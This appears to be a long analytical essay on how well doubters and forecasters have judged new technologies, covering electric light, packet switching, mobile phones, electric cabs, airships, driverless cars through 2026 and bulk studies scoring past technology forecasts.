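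William Preece, later engineer in chief of the British Post Office, published calculations that he thought proved electricity from a central station could never replace gas in homes. He concluded that if n lamps shared a supply, the power reaching each would be proportional to 1/n². Ten lamps would each get a hundredth of the power that a lamp on its own would get, so all ten together would get only a tenth.

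Whether this is true depends on the lamps. Let the supply have a voltage E, let r be the resistance of the generator and shared wires, and connect n lamps side by side, each with resistance R. The current in each lamp is E / (R + nr), so the power it receives is:

E²R / (R + nr)²

If nr is much larger than R, the power to each lamp is close to E²R / (n²r²), which is Preece's rule. If R is much larger than nr, it is close to E² / R, which doesn't depend on the number of lamps. For instance, with a supply resistance of 0.1 ohms, going from one lamp to 100 cuts the power to each by 99% if the lamps have a resistance of 1 ohm, but by only 17% if they have 100 ohms.

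The failed assumption was that lamps would take a large current through a low resistance. Later in 1879, Edison made a lamp with a thinner carbon filament in a better vacuum. It used less current and lasted much longer than his earlier lamps (JF Ptak Science Books, 2008). A thin filament has a high resistance, so the change that made the lamp practical also made it easier to supply with electricity. A few months earlier, in June 1879, a London journal had published an article called "The Collapse of the Electric Light."

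Some doubters also overlooked what people were already doing. *The Electric Light*, a newspaper item from February 1879, quoted a columnist called Atlas who was surprised that the public was waiting for Edison to divide the light when anyone could see six small lamps lighting a room at the printing office of The Times. Six lamps in one building were weak evidence that electricity could light a city, but they showed that a business could use electric light without waiting for a public network.

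Doubts about supply proved more accurate than doubts about the lamp. In September 1885 The Spectator wrote that perhaps a thousand English households badly wanted electric light and hardly cared what it cost, but still did not have it. The magazine blamed the electrical companies' greed and ignorance, including the enormous cost of dealing with patents. It added that most people could not supply themselves with electricity as Preece could. He was lighting his house with electricity six years after calculating that it would not replace gas.

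### Packet switching and the Internet

Ten years after giving up on computers, Baran was trying to persuade others to rely on them. He joined RAND in 1959 and worked on a communications network that could survive a nuclear attack. His design had no centre, and each switching point, or node, connected to several neighbours. The network cut every message into small blocks that travelled separately from node to node, a method now called packet switching. Baran found that with only three or four times the minimum number of links needed to connect the nodes, nearly every node that survived an attack could still reach the largest group of surviving nodes.

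Engineers at AT&T, which had a monopoly on long-distance calls, knew from experience that signals got worse as they passed through a network. Its analogue system carried a voice as a continuously varying current, and each link added noise and distortion. A call went through five switches at most. Baran wanted messages to pass through many more. Judging by AT&T's experience, this would make them unintelligible.

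In a digital network, however, noise need not accumulate. Each node only has to determine whether an incoming pulse stands for 0 or 1 and then send a fresh one, which in effect checks and repairs the signal easily at every step. Noise causes an error only if it is strong enough on a single link to make one digit look like the other. Baran titled a May 1960 paper "Reliable Digital Communications Systems Using Unreliable Network Repeater Nodes", which is close to the title of von Neumann's lectures.

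The digital specialists at AT&T's own Bell Labs, which was developing digital transmission over existing copper telephone wires, understood Baran's argument best, but he recalled that headquarters considered them impractical. Others raised more specific objections. When people doubted that blocks of data would reach their destinations, he and his colleagues simulated the network. When they said that each node would need a huge computer, he designed one on paper and showed that it could be fairly small. The military's existing switches filled whole rooms partly because they stored every message, apparently so that operators could prove they were not to blame for any loss. A faster network could do without those records.

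AT&T also had reasons to resist that were unrelated to reliability. Baran remembered Jack Osterman of AT&T telling him that the network couldn't possibly work, and that if it did, the company would not help create its own competitor. New equipment also had to work with everything AT&T had already installed. These are one side's recollections from almost 30 years later, and the Colossus story shows how inaccurate such recollections can become.

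AT&T's opposition did not stop the project by itself. The Air Force supported it, and an outside review was favourable. But in 1966 the Defense Department assigned long-distance networks to its Defense Communications Agency, which Baran thought would botch the job. He and an official who controlled funding agreed to wait for a more capable organisation. Vint Cerf, who helped design the Internet's protocols, remembers it differently. He wrote in *Internet-history Digest, Vol 50, Issue 6* (2024) that the agency turned Baran away because it thought it already knew how to build networks. In 1969 another part of the Defense Department built the Arpanet, from which the Internet grew. Motherboard's *RIP Paul Baran, Who Didn't Invent the Internet* notes that the Arpanet borrowed from Baran's proposals.

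By 1995 packet switching clearly worked, but Robert Metcalfe, who had invented Ethernet, a widely used way of connecting computers in a building, argued that the Internet could not cope with its own growth. In InfoWorld on 4 December he predicted that it would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996, and gave 11 reasons. One, quoted in Elon University's database of predictions, was capacity. He argued that the Internet was already overloaded at times, such as after the verdict in the O.J. Simpson trial, and that its protocols handled overload badly. He also thought the flat rate most users paid could never pay for the capacity that further growth would require. The 1995 Blog (2015) lists security breaches and demand for online video among his other reasons.

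Metcalfe's observations about congestion were fair, but he was wrong that flat-rate pricing would prevent providers from adding capacity, and the Internet kept growing. In April 1997 he ate a copy of his column in front of about 1,000 people. In *Eating My Collapse Column* (Metcalfe, 1997), he explained that the Internet had not suffered a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lost a billion hours. In the largest outage of 1996, at the online service AOL, users lost 118 million hours, about 12% of that, and the failure was confined to one company. But Metcalfe thought that everyone had been lucky, and he still wanted providers to cooperate more.

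Metcalfe's forecast of an Internet collapse was much better than most dismissals because it had a date, reasons and a measurable outcome, and he graded it himself. It was also narrower than people tend to remember. A March 1996 column, which Khare (1996) reposted in *Metcalfe reiterates Inet collapse theory*, repeats the warning but says Metcalfe was optimistic about the Internet in the long run. It cites, without much alarm, a projection that the number of web users would rise from 8 million in 1995 to more than 200 million in 2000.

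### Mobile telephones

The best-known failed forecast about mobile phones is that the United States would have about 900,000 users by 2000. Time's *In 1980, Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be* gives the official figure as 109 million, about 120 times the forecast.

Sources disagree about who made the forecast. WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History* places it in a document that AT&T filed with the Federal Communications Commission, where the cable television operator Craig McCaw came across it in 1981. The business professor Sisodia, writing in the 1990s, credited it to AT&T's Bell Labs. InvestSMART attributes it to the consulting firm McKinsey, which it says gave AT&T the figure in 1980. The newsletter So What? describes it as McKinsey's forecast for the whole world. These accounts could partly agree, since AT&T might have filed a number it got from a consultant. But they are all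 later retellings, and only the account of the filing describes someone reading the figure at the time.

Other evidence shows that people in the industry did hold such low expectations. Motorola, which had made the first handheld mobile phone, projected a total of 207,399 phones for ten major American markets in 2000, according to figures from a November 1980 magazine article that Time reproduces. It is unclear whether this meant users or sales. According to the same article, most mobile phones would be in cars, but pocket phones could become important if someone got them to work indoors.

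So What? attributes the doubts to heavy handsets, weak batteries, patchy coverage and high prices. The newsletter is a weak source for what the forecasters thought, but these were real drawbacks. Leinster (1984), in *Mobile phones*, reported prices of $2,500 for a car phone and $4,000 for a truly portable one. If phones had stayed that expensive, a market of around a million might have been a sensible guess.

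Prices and quality changed, however, and Time magazine points to economies of scale and the competition that followed the breakup of AT&T. Revenue from additional customers also paid for better coverage, which made a phone more useful to the next customer. According to RCR Wireless, a trade publication, the American industry grew from a few hundred cell sites to 60,000 in about 15 years. It reached a million subscribers less than four years after commercial service began in October 1983. By 1987 the country had therefore passed the number forecast for 2000, a signed error of about −13 years.

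Forecasts of mobile phone adoption remained too low even after the phones had moved past bulky prototypes and forecasters had data on actual growth. Anderson (1995), in *Competition in the Mobile Communications Industry*, told Congress that subscribers had risen from 340,000 in 1985 to 5.3 million in 1990, or about 73% a year. Yet according to RCR Wireless, projections from 1993 put the total at about 36 million by the end of 1997, when the actual figure was 57 million.

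AT&T lost its cellular licences to its former local companies in the breakup of 1984, and bought its way back in a decade later by paying $11.5 billion for McCaw's company. The usual explanation is that AT&T gave the business away because of the forecast, but Gregson (2001), in *Breaking Ma Bell*, calls the reason a matter of "urban legend". Some people told him that AT&T believed the low forecasts, some that it gave up the licences to strengthen its position elsewhere, and others that it wanted to keep them but expected the government to refuse. One of AT&T's lawyers recalled that nobody saw a future in cellular. McCaw, however, found the figure of 900,000 encouraging. He began buying licences at about $4.50 for each person living in the area they covered, and used AT&T's data to persuade banks to lend him more.

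### The errors these doubters shared

Several of the doubters treated a prototype's failure rate as a property of the technology, but it also depends on how people make, select and use the parts. The codebreakers' radios and Flowers's telephone exchanges contained similar valves but used them very differently. The most useful evidence was therefore knowledge of why valves failed. Flowers and Eckert knew when failures tended to happen and could reduce them, while a doubter who knew only the average life could not tell whether it would improve. In 1949 Baran saw failures that nobody yet understood, so his pessimism was more reasonable, although the remedies came soon afterwards.

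This kind of knowledge can also support doubt. If engineers know what causes a failure but every remedy is too expensive, the current failure rate is a better guide to the future. Preece's formula would have been a good reason for pessimism if nobody could have made a high-resistance lamp.

Another error was to hold a new technology to the existing one's standard in every use. A mobile phone in 1984 was a poor substitute for a desk telephone, but the alternative in a car was no phone at all. The military's switches kept a record of every message because they always had, and Baran's network looked inadequate only to people who assumed it must do the same. Colossus could be under constant repair and still do the work of 15 Robinsons. The existing technology's standard does apply where the new one has to replace it completely. For example, a family that already had gas would not have switched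 to a lamp that burned out in a few hours.

People who raised the infrastructure objection often assumed that a network had to exist before anyone would want to use it. But buildings can have their own generators, as the early users of electric light did, and a phone company can start with cars in one city. Baran expected to send data over existing underground copper wires. The first users then help pay for the larger network. Demand can even grow much faster than the network. In 1998 AT&T's mobile business introduced a national flat rate after adding only 350 towers, about 6% of its total, and its subscribers increased by more than 50%. The network became congested, many customers left, and the company spent $5 billion on equipment in 2001 to catch up.

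The case is not entirely one-sided, because the households in The Spectator had money and wanted electric light, but still waited years for it. The outcome depends on whether early users can get some benefit from a small or borrowed network, and whether they pay enough to extend it. Metcalfe was unusual in directly addressing whether users would pay enough. He worried, reasonably, that flat rates would bring in too little money, but he was wrong.

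### Why lists of failed predictions are weak evidence

Books and websites about innovation often list foolish predictions by experts. One favourite has Charles Duell, the US patent commissioner, saying in 1899 that everything that could be invented had been invented, but there is no record that he said it. The idea may come from an earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, who marvelled in 1843 at how much people were inventing and wrote that the pace of progress seemed to presage a time when "human improvement must end".

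Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, is also often quoted as saying in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, but nobody has found a record of that either. Baran's interview contains a similar story that is better documented. Over lunch in 1949, older engineers at Eckert and Mauchly's company guessed that they might eventually sell a dozen computers, and asked what sort of business that would be. Programming even a simple problem took a roomful of people, so they reasoned that few organisations could need a machine to solve the same problem again and again. This story is more useful than the Watson quotation because it includes the engineers' reasoning. They were wrong because programming later became much easier.

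Real quotations can mislead too. A list that includes Metcalfe's prediction of an Internet collapse but omits his long-run optimism makes a warning about one year look like a dismissal of the Internet. Retellings of the 900,000 forecast have changed who made it and even which area it covered, and the popular story of Colossus includes a refusal by Bletchley Park for which Haigh and Priestley could find no evidence. Such changes usually make the doubter look more foolish and the inventor more heroic.

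Even an accurate list of wrongly dismissed technologies is little help in estimating how often doubters are wrong. Suppose experts had dismissed 1,000 technologies and were right about 950 of them. The other 50 would be more than enough to fill a page with amusing mistakes. If the experts had been right about only 100, the page would look the same. It would show that experts sometimes dismiss technologies that later succeed, but not whether they are wrong 5% or 90% of the time. Similarly, lists of flying cars and other failed promises don't show how often promised technologies fail.

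Valves, electric light, packet switching and mobile phones are famous because they succeeded, so they cannot be used to estimate that percentage either. A researcher would have to collect dismissals from some past date, regardless of how they turned out, and then count the outcomes. Mullins's collection cannot be used for this because it has no negative forecasts.

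## Technologies whose doubters were right, at least for decades

Electric cabs, passenger airships and driverless cars all carried paying passengers but then fell far short of what their supporters expected. These cases were hand-picked, as the successes were, so they can't show how often doubters are right either, but they can show which premises must be true for the reliability objection to succeed.

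### Electric cabs

On 19 August 1897 the London Electrical Cab Company put battery-powered cabs on the streets, where the alternative was a horse-drawn cab. The Science Museum's *Bersey electric cab* gives their range as 30 miles and their top speed as 9 miles an hour. It quotes their designer, Walter Bersey, then 23, as seeing "no apparent limit to the hopes and expectations of the electric artisans".

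The company had dealt with the most obvious problem, that a cab with a flat battery earns nothing. According to an 1896 description in IET Archives' *Its possibilities are simply boundless* (2018), each set of batteries sat in a tray and could be swapped for a fresh set in two minutes, while recharging the old one took two or three hours. Staff swapped the batteries at the company's own depot, so it did not need a public charging network.

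Range was not the main obstacle either. Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industry, records 71 cabs in operation in December 1898 and a letter two months later in which Bersey wrote that the cabs had covered more than 500,000 miles. Whether they did so in 18 months or in five is unclear, but either way each working cab probably averaged between 25 and 50 miles a day, which was possible with one or two sets of batteries.

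But the company could not run the cabs cheaply enough. It let them at the same rate as other London cabs, as The Engineer reported at the launch, so it could not pass on higher costs. The cabs broke down, and batteries and tyres were expensive. Each cab weighed about 1,600 kilograms, which probably added to the wear on the tyres. The company also tried to generate its own electricity, and the blog urban75 lists the failure of that venture among the reasons it stopped running cabs in August 1899.

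Electric cabs that relied on swapping batteries at a depot also started work in New York in 1897. Investors planned to put thousands of such cabs in American cities, but the Electric Vehicle Company, which ran the New York cabs, went bankrupt in 1907.

A doubter in 1897 would have been right that the failures would cost too much and would not get cheaper in time. Petrol cabs reached London about four years after Bersey's disappeared, and mass production then made petrol vehicles much cheaper. Electric vehicles survived in a few uses with short, regular routes, such as deliveries for the department store Harrods, which used electric vans until 1918.

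The journalist Mick Hamer, whom The Open University quotes, gives more weight to bad luck. The company behind London's electric buses was a fraud, and he argues that if battery power had worked for buses, other vehicles might have followed. Honest management might well have kept more electric buses running, but it is harder to see how that would have made batteries light and cheap enough for private cars.

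Electric cars came back about a century later, mainly because of a better battery. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991 for video cameras, whose buyers needed only a small battery and would pay extra for a light one. Manufacturers then improved them for phones and laptops, and between 2010 and 2024 the price of car batteries per unit of stored energy fell by about 90%. An electric car that weighs as much as Bersey's cab can now go more than 200 miles on a charge. Governments also began to act against exhaust fumes. Since January 2018, London has licensed new taxis only if they can run for some distance without producing any. In 2024, more than one in five new cars sold worldwide was electric or a plug-in hybrid.

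### Rigid airships

A rigid airship has a metal frame that holds separate bags of lifting gas. Before the First World War, the German airline DELAG carried about 10,000 paying passengers in airships without a passenger death, although it wrecked several airships. After the war, airships were for some years the only aircraft that could carry passengers across an ocean in comfort. Doubters argued that such large, light aircraft would not survive bad weather and that their hydrogen could catch fire.

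Airships did burn and break up, as doubters had warned. The British R38 broke up over the Humber in 1921, killing 44 people. The British R101 crashed in France on its way to India in 1930, killing 48 of the 54 people aboard, and Britain then gave up on airships. The US Navy filled its airships with helium, which does not burn, but bad weather or structural failure still destroyed three of the four rigid airships it flew. The loss of one of them, the Akron, killed 73 of the 76 people aboard in 1933. The German Hindenburg, which used hydrogen, caught fire while landing in New Jersey in May 1937, killing 35 people aboard and one on the ground.

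The Graf Zeppelin's safety record, which supporters of airships could cite, was too short to prove much. It made about 590 flights between 1928 and 1937 and covered more than a million miles without injuring a passenger, but the Hindenburg crashed on its 63rd flight. By the method used to calculate how many test miles driverless cars need, 590 flights without a fatal accident show with 95% confidence only that such accidents happen on fewer than about one flight in 200.

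Airships had little chance to improve because there were so few of them. Each was very expensive and often differed a lot from the one before, so engineers learned from a handful of wrecks rather than thousands of small failures. They could not test a ship to destruction and build another, as a manufacturer could with a valve. Failures in the air were also very hard to contain because the crew could not simply stop.

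Helium would have removed the risk of fire, but the United States controlled nearly all of the world's supply and in 1938 refused to sell any to Germany. Helium also lifts about 7% less than hydrogen, which can cut an airship's payload by almost half. If the ship, its engines and its fuel take up 85% of the lift from hydrogen, switching to helium reduces the payload from 15% of that lift to 8%.

In June 1939 Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic by flying boat in about a day, compared with two or three days on the Hindenburg. Designers might have built a safe passenger airship with another decade of work, but by then few passengers would have wanted to fly on one.

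### What companies promised for driverless cars

In the 2010s many companies predicted when self-driving cars would arrive. The forecasts below are well known partly because they failed, so they are not a representative sample, but they came from firms with extensive inside knowledge.

| Forecast | What it promised | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people using driverless cars within five years | Happened in part of Phoenix in October 2020 |
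| Nissan, 2013 | Several self-driving models on sale by 2020 | None that can do without a human supervisor |
| Ford, 2016 | Large numbers of cars without steering wheels, for ride services, in 2021 | None; Ford's partner Argo closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Human drivers still give most rides |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars built within two years of the start of production, enough for a million trips a day | About 4,000 vehicles and 70,000 trips a day |
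| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | About 1,500 on the Texas register |

Brin's forecast has a signed error of about three years. He was looking five years ahead, so under Mullins's rule it would have been a hit if it had come true within 18 months of September 2017. A generous scorer could still count it as a hit, because Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was already driving selected families around Phoenix in 2017, though with an employee behind the wheel. The other forecasts have no signed error because they still have not come true.

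Chris Urmson, who ran Google's driverless car project, made a better forecast in March 2016. He said that estimates ranged from three years to thirty, and that both ends of the range were partly right because the cars would probably come first to places with good weather and easy roads. His forecast is hard to score because he gave no probabilities, but driverless cars did come first to such places.

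### Why rare situations caused such long delays

By 2015, self-driving cars could already handle ordinary driving. People who doubted the forecast dates argued that the cars would keep meeting situations nobody had prepared them for, and this proved true.

An invented example shows why that is so slow to fix. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation that a car can't handle, and each comes up once in ten million miles. Together they cause a failure every 10,000 miles. After a million miles of testing, the engineers will have met only about 95 of them. If they fix all of those, the failure rate falls by less than 10%. After ten million miles they will have met about 630. In reality, some situations are more common than others. The most common tend to turn up first, so early progress is faster than in this example and later progress is slower.

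A response that is safe in most situations can make an unusual one worse. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman whom another car had just knocked into its path. The driverless car stopped, then tried to pull over, as programmed, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year.

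Waymo has encountered such situations as it has grown. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because some had illegally passed stopped school buses, according to the transport campaigner Hatlestad (2026) in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*. It recalled nearly 4,000 in May 2026 after floodwater washed one off a road in San Antonio. After a software update, another car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November Waymo stopped service in San Francisco during heavy rain because cars were blocking flooded junctions, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

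Freeways have been especially difficult. Waymo began driving on California freeways in November 2025, stopped in May after cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June, and returned in July. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the state barred it from freeways again on 11 November, after three cars entered a closed construction zone and another tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped using freeways in every American market. Nobody was hurt in the construction zone, but the same kind of failure had recurred after a recall meant to fix it.

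When a self-driving car can't handle a situation on a city street, it can usually stop and get help from a person. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles and 4 times per 100 rides, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The cars still need people quite often, but one person can help many cars as long as they don't all need help at once.

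In December 2025, a fire at a substation in San Francisco cut power to the traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dead lights as four-way stops, but many froze. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by Fast Company, reports that the remote staff could not keep up. Cars stood still for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. The remote staff were overwhelmed because a single cause affected many cars, just as voting among copies of a machine fails when the copies share a design fault.

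### Driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a human driver in February 2023. It has since driven more than 270 million. Up to March 2026, its cars had 0.71 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo publishes its method and a list of the crashes so that other researchers can check them.

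The human figure includes an allowance for crashes not reported to police, which Waymo assumes are 32% of injury crashes. Without that allowance, the reduction would be about 73%. Crashes that set off an airbag are less likely to go unreported, and for those the reduction is 82% without any allowance. The comparison excludes human driving on freeways, so it doesn't show whether Waymo is safer there.

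Waymo's reduction in injuries relative to human drivers also differs between cities, mostly because the human injury rates differ. Waymo's own rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are fairly close, at 0.70 and 0.91 per million miles. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 62% in Los Angeles because the human rate that Waymo uses for San Francisco is three times the one it uses for Los Angeles.

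More driving has meant more crashes in total. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), while the rate per mile fell. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo reported 6.0 collisions of any kind per million miles in California, the lowest of the seven quarters with comparable data. But crash figures leave out some harm, such as the delayed ambulance. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* cites a CNN analysis that found hundreds of alleged incidents, including cars running red lights or driving into crime scenes. Waymo called these largely isolated.

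Tesla has much less evidence. It reported no injuries in 3.11 million miles with no supervisor in the car, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. That is short of the 3.9 million injury-free miles the RAND calculation requires, and Tesla drove them on slow streets, where serious injuries are less likely.

Waymo operates in about 15 American cities. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) counts 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 Waymo vehicles on the Texas register in mid-November, though not all of them carry passengers. Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, had reached 30 cities by October, some only for testing, according to 杨 (2026),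 in *百度Q3财报*. Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα* cites an International Energy Agency estimate of about 8,000 robotaxis worldwide.

Waymo is a real business but a tiny part of road transport. It drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, a rate equal to roughly one mile in 16,000 of all American driving. It is not yet clear that the business is profitable. Waymo's cars had no passenger aboard for nearly half of their California miles in the third quarter. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the division of Alphabet that contains Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million.

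Forecasts for driverless taxis are still too early. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, from about 2025, extrapolated Waymo's recent growth to a million rides a week by early 2026, when the actual figure was about 400,000. In February 2026 Waymo expected to pass a million by the end of the year, according to World Journal's *Waymo預估：年底付費搭乘次數可望逾百萬*. To do that, it would have to double its latest published figure within weeks.

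### What an observer could have seen at the time

Four signs might have helped people judge these technologies early on: whether failures were becoming rarer, whether people could contain them, whether there was an initial use in which they were tolerable, and whether the established alternative was improving faster. Each sign is a good guide to some of these technologies but misleading for others.

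Driverless cars were clearly failing less often. According to Waymo's public reports, its test drivers in California took over from the software about 0.8 times per thousand miles in 2015 and about 0.09 times in 2018, nearly a ninefold improvement in three years. It was harder to see how much further the rate had to fall. In 2018 the test drivers still took over once in 11,000 miles, while human drivers have an injury crash about once in 256,000 miles, by Waymo's current figures. The comparison is crude because most takeovers do not prevent an injury, but closing that whole gap at the same pace would have taken until about 2023. This was a better forecast than 2020, though partly by luck, because the takeover rate hardly improved in 2019.

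A falling failure rate is useful only with an estimate of how low users need it to be. It is also hard to observe when a technology has few examples. Someone who watched only the airship Graf Zeppelin would have seen nine years without a fatal accident.

The burden of containing a failure did more to separate these cases from the wrongly dismissed technologies. ENIAC's staff learned to fix faults quickly, and Baran's network could clean up a signal at almost no cost. An airship's crew had no comparable way to contain a failure. Bersey's company could deal with a flat battery in two minutes, but it had to keep spare batteries for its cabs, and batteries were among the things it could least afford. An observer should therefore ask how great the burden is, as well as whether anyone can contain the failure, and should include the burden on other people, such as the San Francisco firefighters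 who had to clear a stalled car on the way to the substation. An observer who used this test would have been too optimistic about driverless cars if they had assumed that stopping was always safe and help always available.

Waymo benefited from a first use that tolerated its technology's limits. KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo and Tesla have concentrated on the Sun Belt, and that Waymo's northernmost service area is Denver. Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017. But a first use does not always lead to others. Delivery vans suited electric power very well, yet for decades they led to little else. Batteries for video cameras eventually helped revive the electric car, and nobody studying cabs in 1899 would have thought to look for such a use.

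Comparing rates of improvement correctly favoured aeroplanes over airships. Aeroplanes were improving much faster, partly because manufacturers built so many of them. An observer who compared the two as they stood in 1930 would have preferred the airship, because no aeroplane could yet carry paying passengers across the Atlantic. Comparing electric cabs only with horses, the incumbent, would have been misleading, because horses were not improving and the serious competition came from petrol engines, another new technology with its own reliability problems. Human drivers improve slowly. American road deaths per mile fell by about 37% between 1994 and 2013, or a little over 2% a year. That was a good reason to expect driverless cars to become safer than people eventually, but not by any particular date.

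An observer who used all four signs in 2016 would probably have rejected both "by 2020" and "never" for driverless cars, and expected them to spread slowly from places where driving was easy. The same signs would have made an observer pessimistic about airships in 1930. They are less decisive for electric cabs in 1897, which had a suitable first use, a quick way to deal with flat batteries and an incumbent that was not improving. An observer would also have needed to know the cost of batteries and tyres in daily service, which the company learned only by running the cabs. It is easy to choose signs that fit so few cases when the outcomes are already known, so the signs would need testing on technologies whose outcomes the tester did not know.

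### "Never" and "not yet"

Whether doubters of all three technologies were right depended on the period their predictions covered. Somebody who said in 1897 that electric vehicles would not replace other cabs within 20 years was right. But the weak lead batteries in those cabs were poor evidence that electric vehicles never would, because that prediction also covered every battery yet to be invented.

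An investor in Bersey's company lost money whether the doubters were right for decades or forever, and gained nothing from the success of electric cars a century later. A government deciding whether to fund battery research had reason to care about the longer period. It needed to know whether the obstacle was a law of nature or a lack of good materials, and it could not learn that from the failure of one cab company.

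Whether doubts about driverless cars were right depends on the place and road conditions as well as the date. Doubters who said the cars would not arrive by 2020 were right about nearly every city, although Waymo just managed to open its service in part of Phoenix that year. Those who said "never" were wrong about dry city streets within a few years. The question is still open for freeways with construction work and for towns with heavy snow, where sceptics have been right so far. Passenger airships have not come back in nearly 90 years, but LTA Research, a California company, has been test-flying a new rigid helium airship since 2024, so even here doubters can claim only to have been right so far.

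## Past forecasts scored in bulk

Hand-picked cases cannot show how often forecasts fail, so several researchers have taken whole lists of old forecasts and scored every item they could check. In four such studies, the overall score for forecasts made more than ten years ahead ranged from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each researcher counted as correct, so the scores mean little without the scoring rules.

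### Forecasts with a deadline

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight experts rate all 100. According to Muehlhauser (2017), 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 something that had not happened yet, and 4 and 5 predictions that were wrong or baffling. About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as a pass.

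The panel gave some of its highest ratings to forecasts of cheap high-capacity communications, widespread use of computers in business, and direct broadcasts from satellites to homes. It gave its lowest ratings to forecasts of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and inexpensive missile defence.

Averaging the panellists' grades is a strange way to decide whether a forecast came true. If seven panellists graded a forecast 2 and the eighth graded it 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed, although seven of the eight thought it had come true. If four graded it 1 and four graded it 3, the average was exactly 2 and it passed. But the overall result does not seem to depend much on this rule. Hines, the futurist who had graded his own forecasts for 2025, graded the same list alone and found that 49% had clearly happened. He thought another 25% were close, so a grader who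 accepted near misses could have reported 74%.

Forecasts about computers and communications did much better than the rest. Albright's panel found about 80% of them correct, but no more than 50% in any of the other eight fields, which included transport, health, materials and defence.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They listed another 25 innovations separately as less likely, with odds between 5 to 1 against and 5 to 1 on, from which Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the main 100 a chance of more than 83%. If they gave each one 90%, their Brier score was about 0.45. They would have had a better score, 0.25, if they had given every innovation an even chance.

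Military forecasts show a similar gap between information technology and everything else. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five sets of writings dated 1991 to 2000, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements in their own fields, usually marking them true or false but sometimes giving partial credit.

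The average score was 0.76. It was 0.87 for sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, and 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Kott and Perconti quote Albright, who attributed the pattern in his own data to the steady trends in cost and capability that computing already had in 1967.

The 76% figure depends on an easy test. A technology counted as available if anyone in the world had tested a finished system, put one on sale, or used one even experimentally. It did not have to be common, affordable or effective in battle. Kott and Perconti chose this test because armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment. But the test measures capability, so a forecast can pass it even when doubts about the technology's reliability and use are also correct.

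Kott and Perconti also reported a figure of 89% when they counted forecasts that pointed to a promising direction of research as successes. Under that rule, a forecast of a system that is still unfinished after 30 years can count as a success if the research has advanced and continues. Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director, so they had some stake in showing that forecasts can guide research spending.

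Other choices could have moved the score in either direction. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to assess. They also removed qualifications, so that "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available", which penalizes cautious forecasts when the technology failed to arrive and gives them too much credit when it did. And they published two years before the deadline, so a few forecasts scored as failures could still have come true.

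### Forecasts with a date

A forecast that something will exist "by 2020" is right whether that thing arrives in 1999 or 2019, so neither of these lists can show how well the forecasters predicted timing. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) studied forecasts that named a year. Their project for the US Defense Department began with about 300 technology forecasts. They counted a forecast as a hit if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, the same rule that Mullins, a member of the team, used later.

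Of the nine attributes tested, only the forecasting method and the length of the forecast made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Kott and Perconti report that 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were hits, compared with 14% of longer ones. The true decline is steeper, because the scoring rule gives a 20-year forecast twice the margin of error of a ten-year forecast.

This 14% is consistent with the 76% for military forecasts because the two tests differ. If someone predicted in 1995 that an invention would appear in 2020, and it appeared in 2005, the forecast would pass the military test but fail the other by several years.

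Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, and experts at predicting whether it would. A 2012 extension of the project again found quantitative trends better than opinion for predicting timing, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Later evidence gives less support to the finding about experts.

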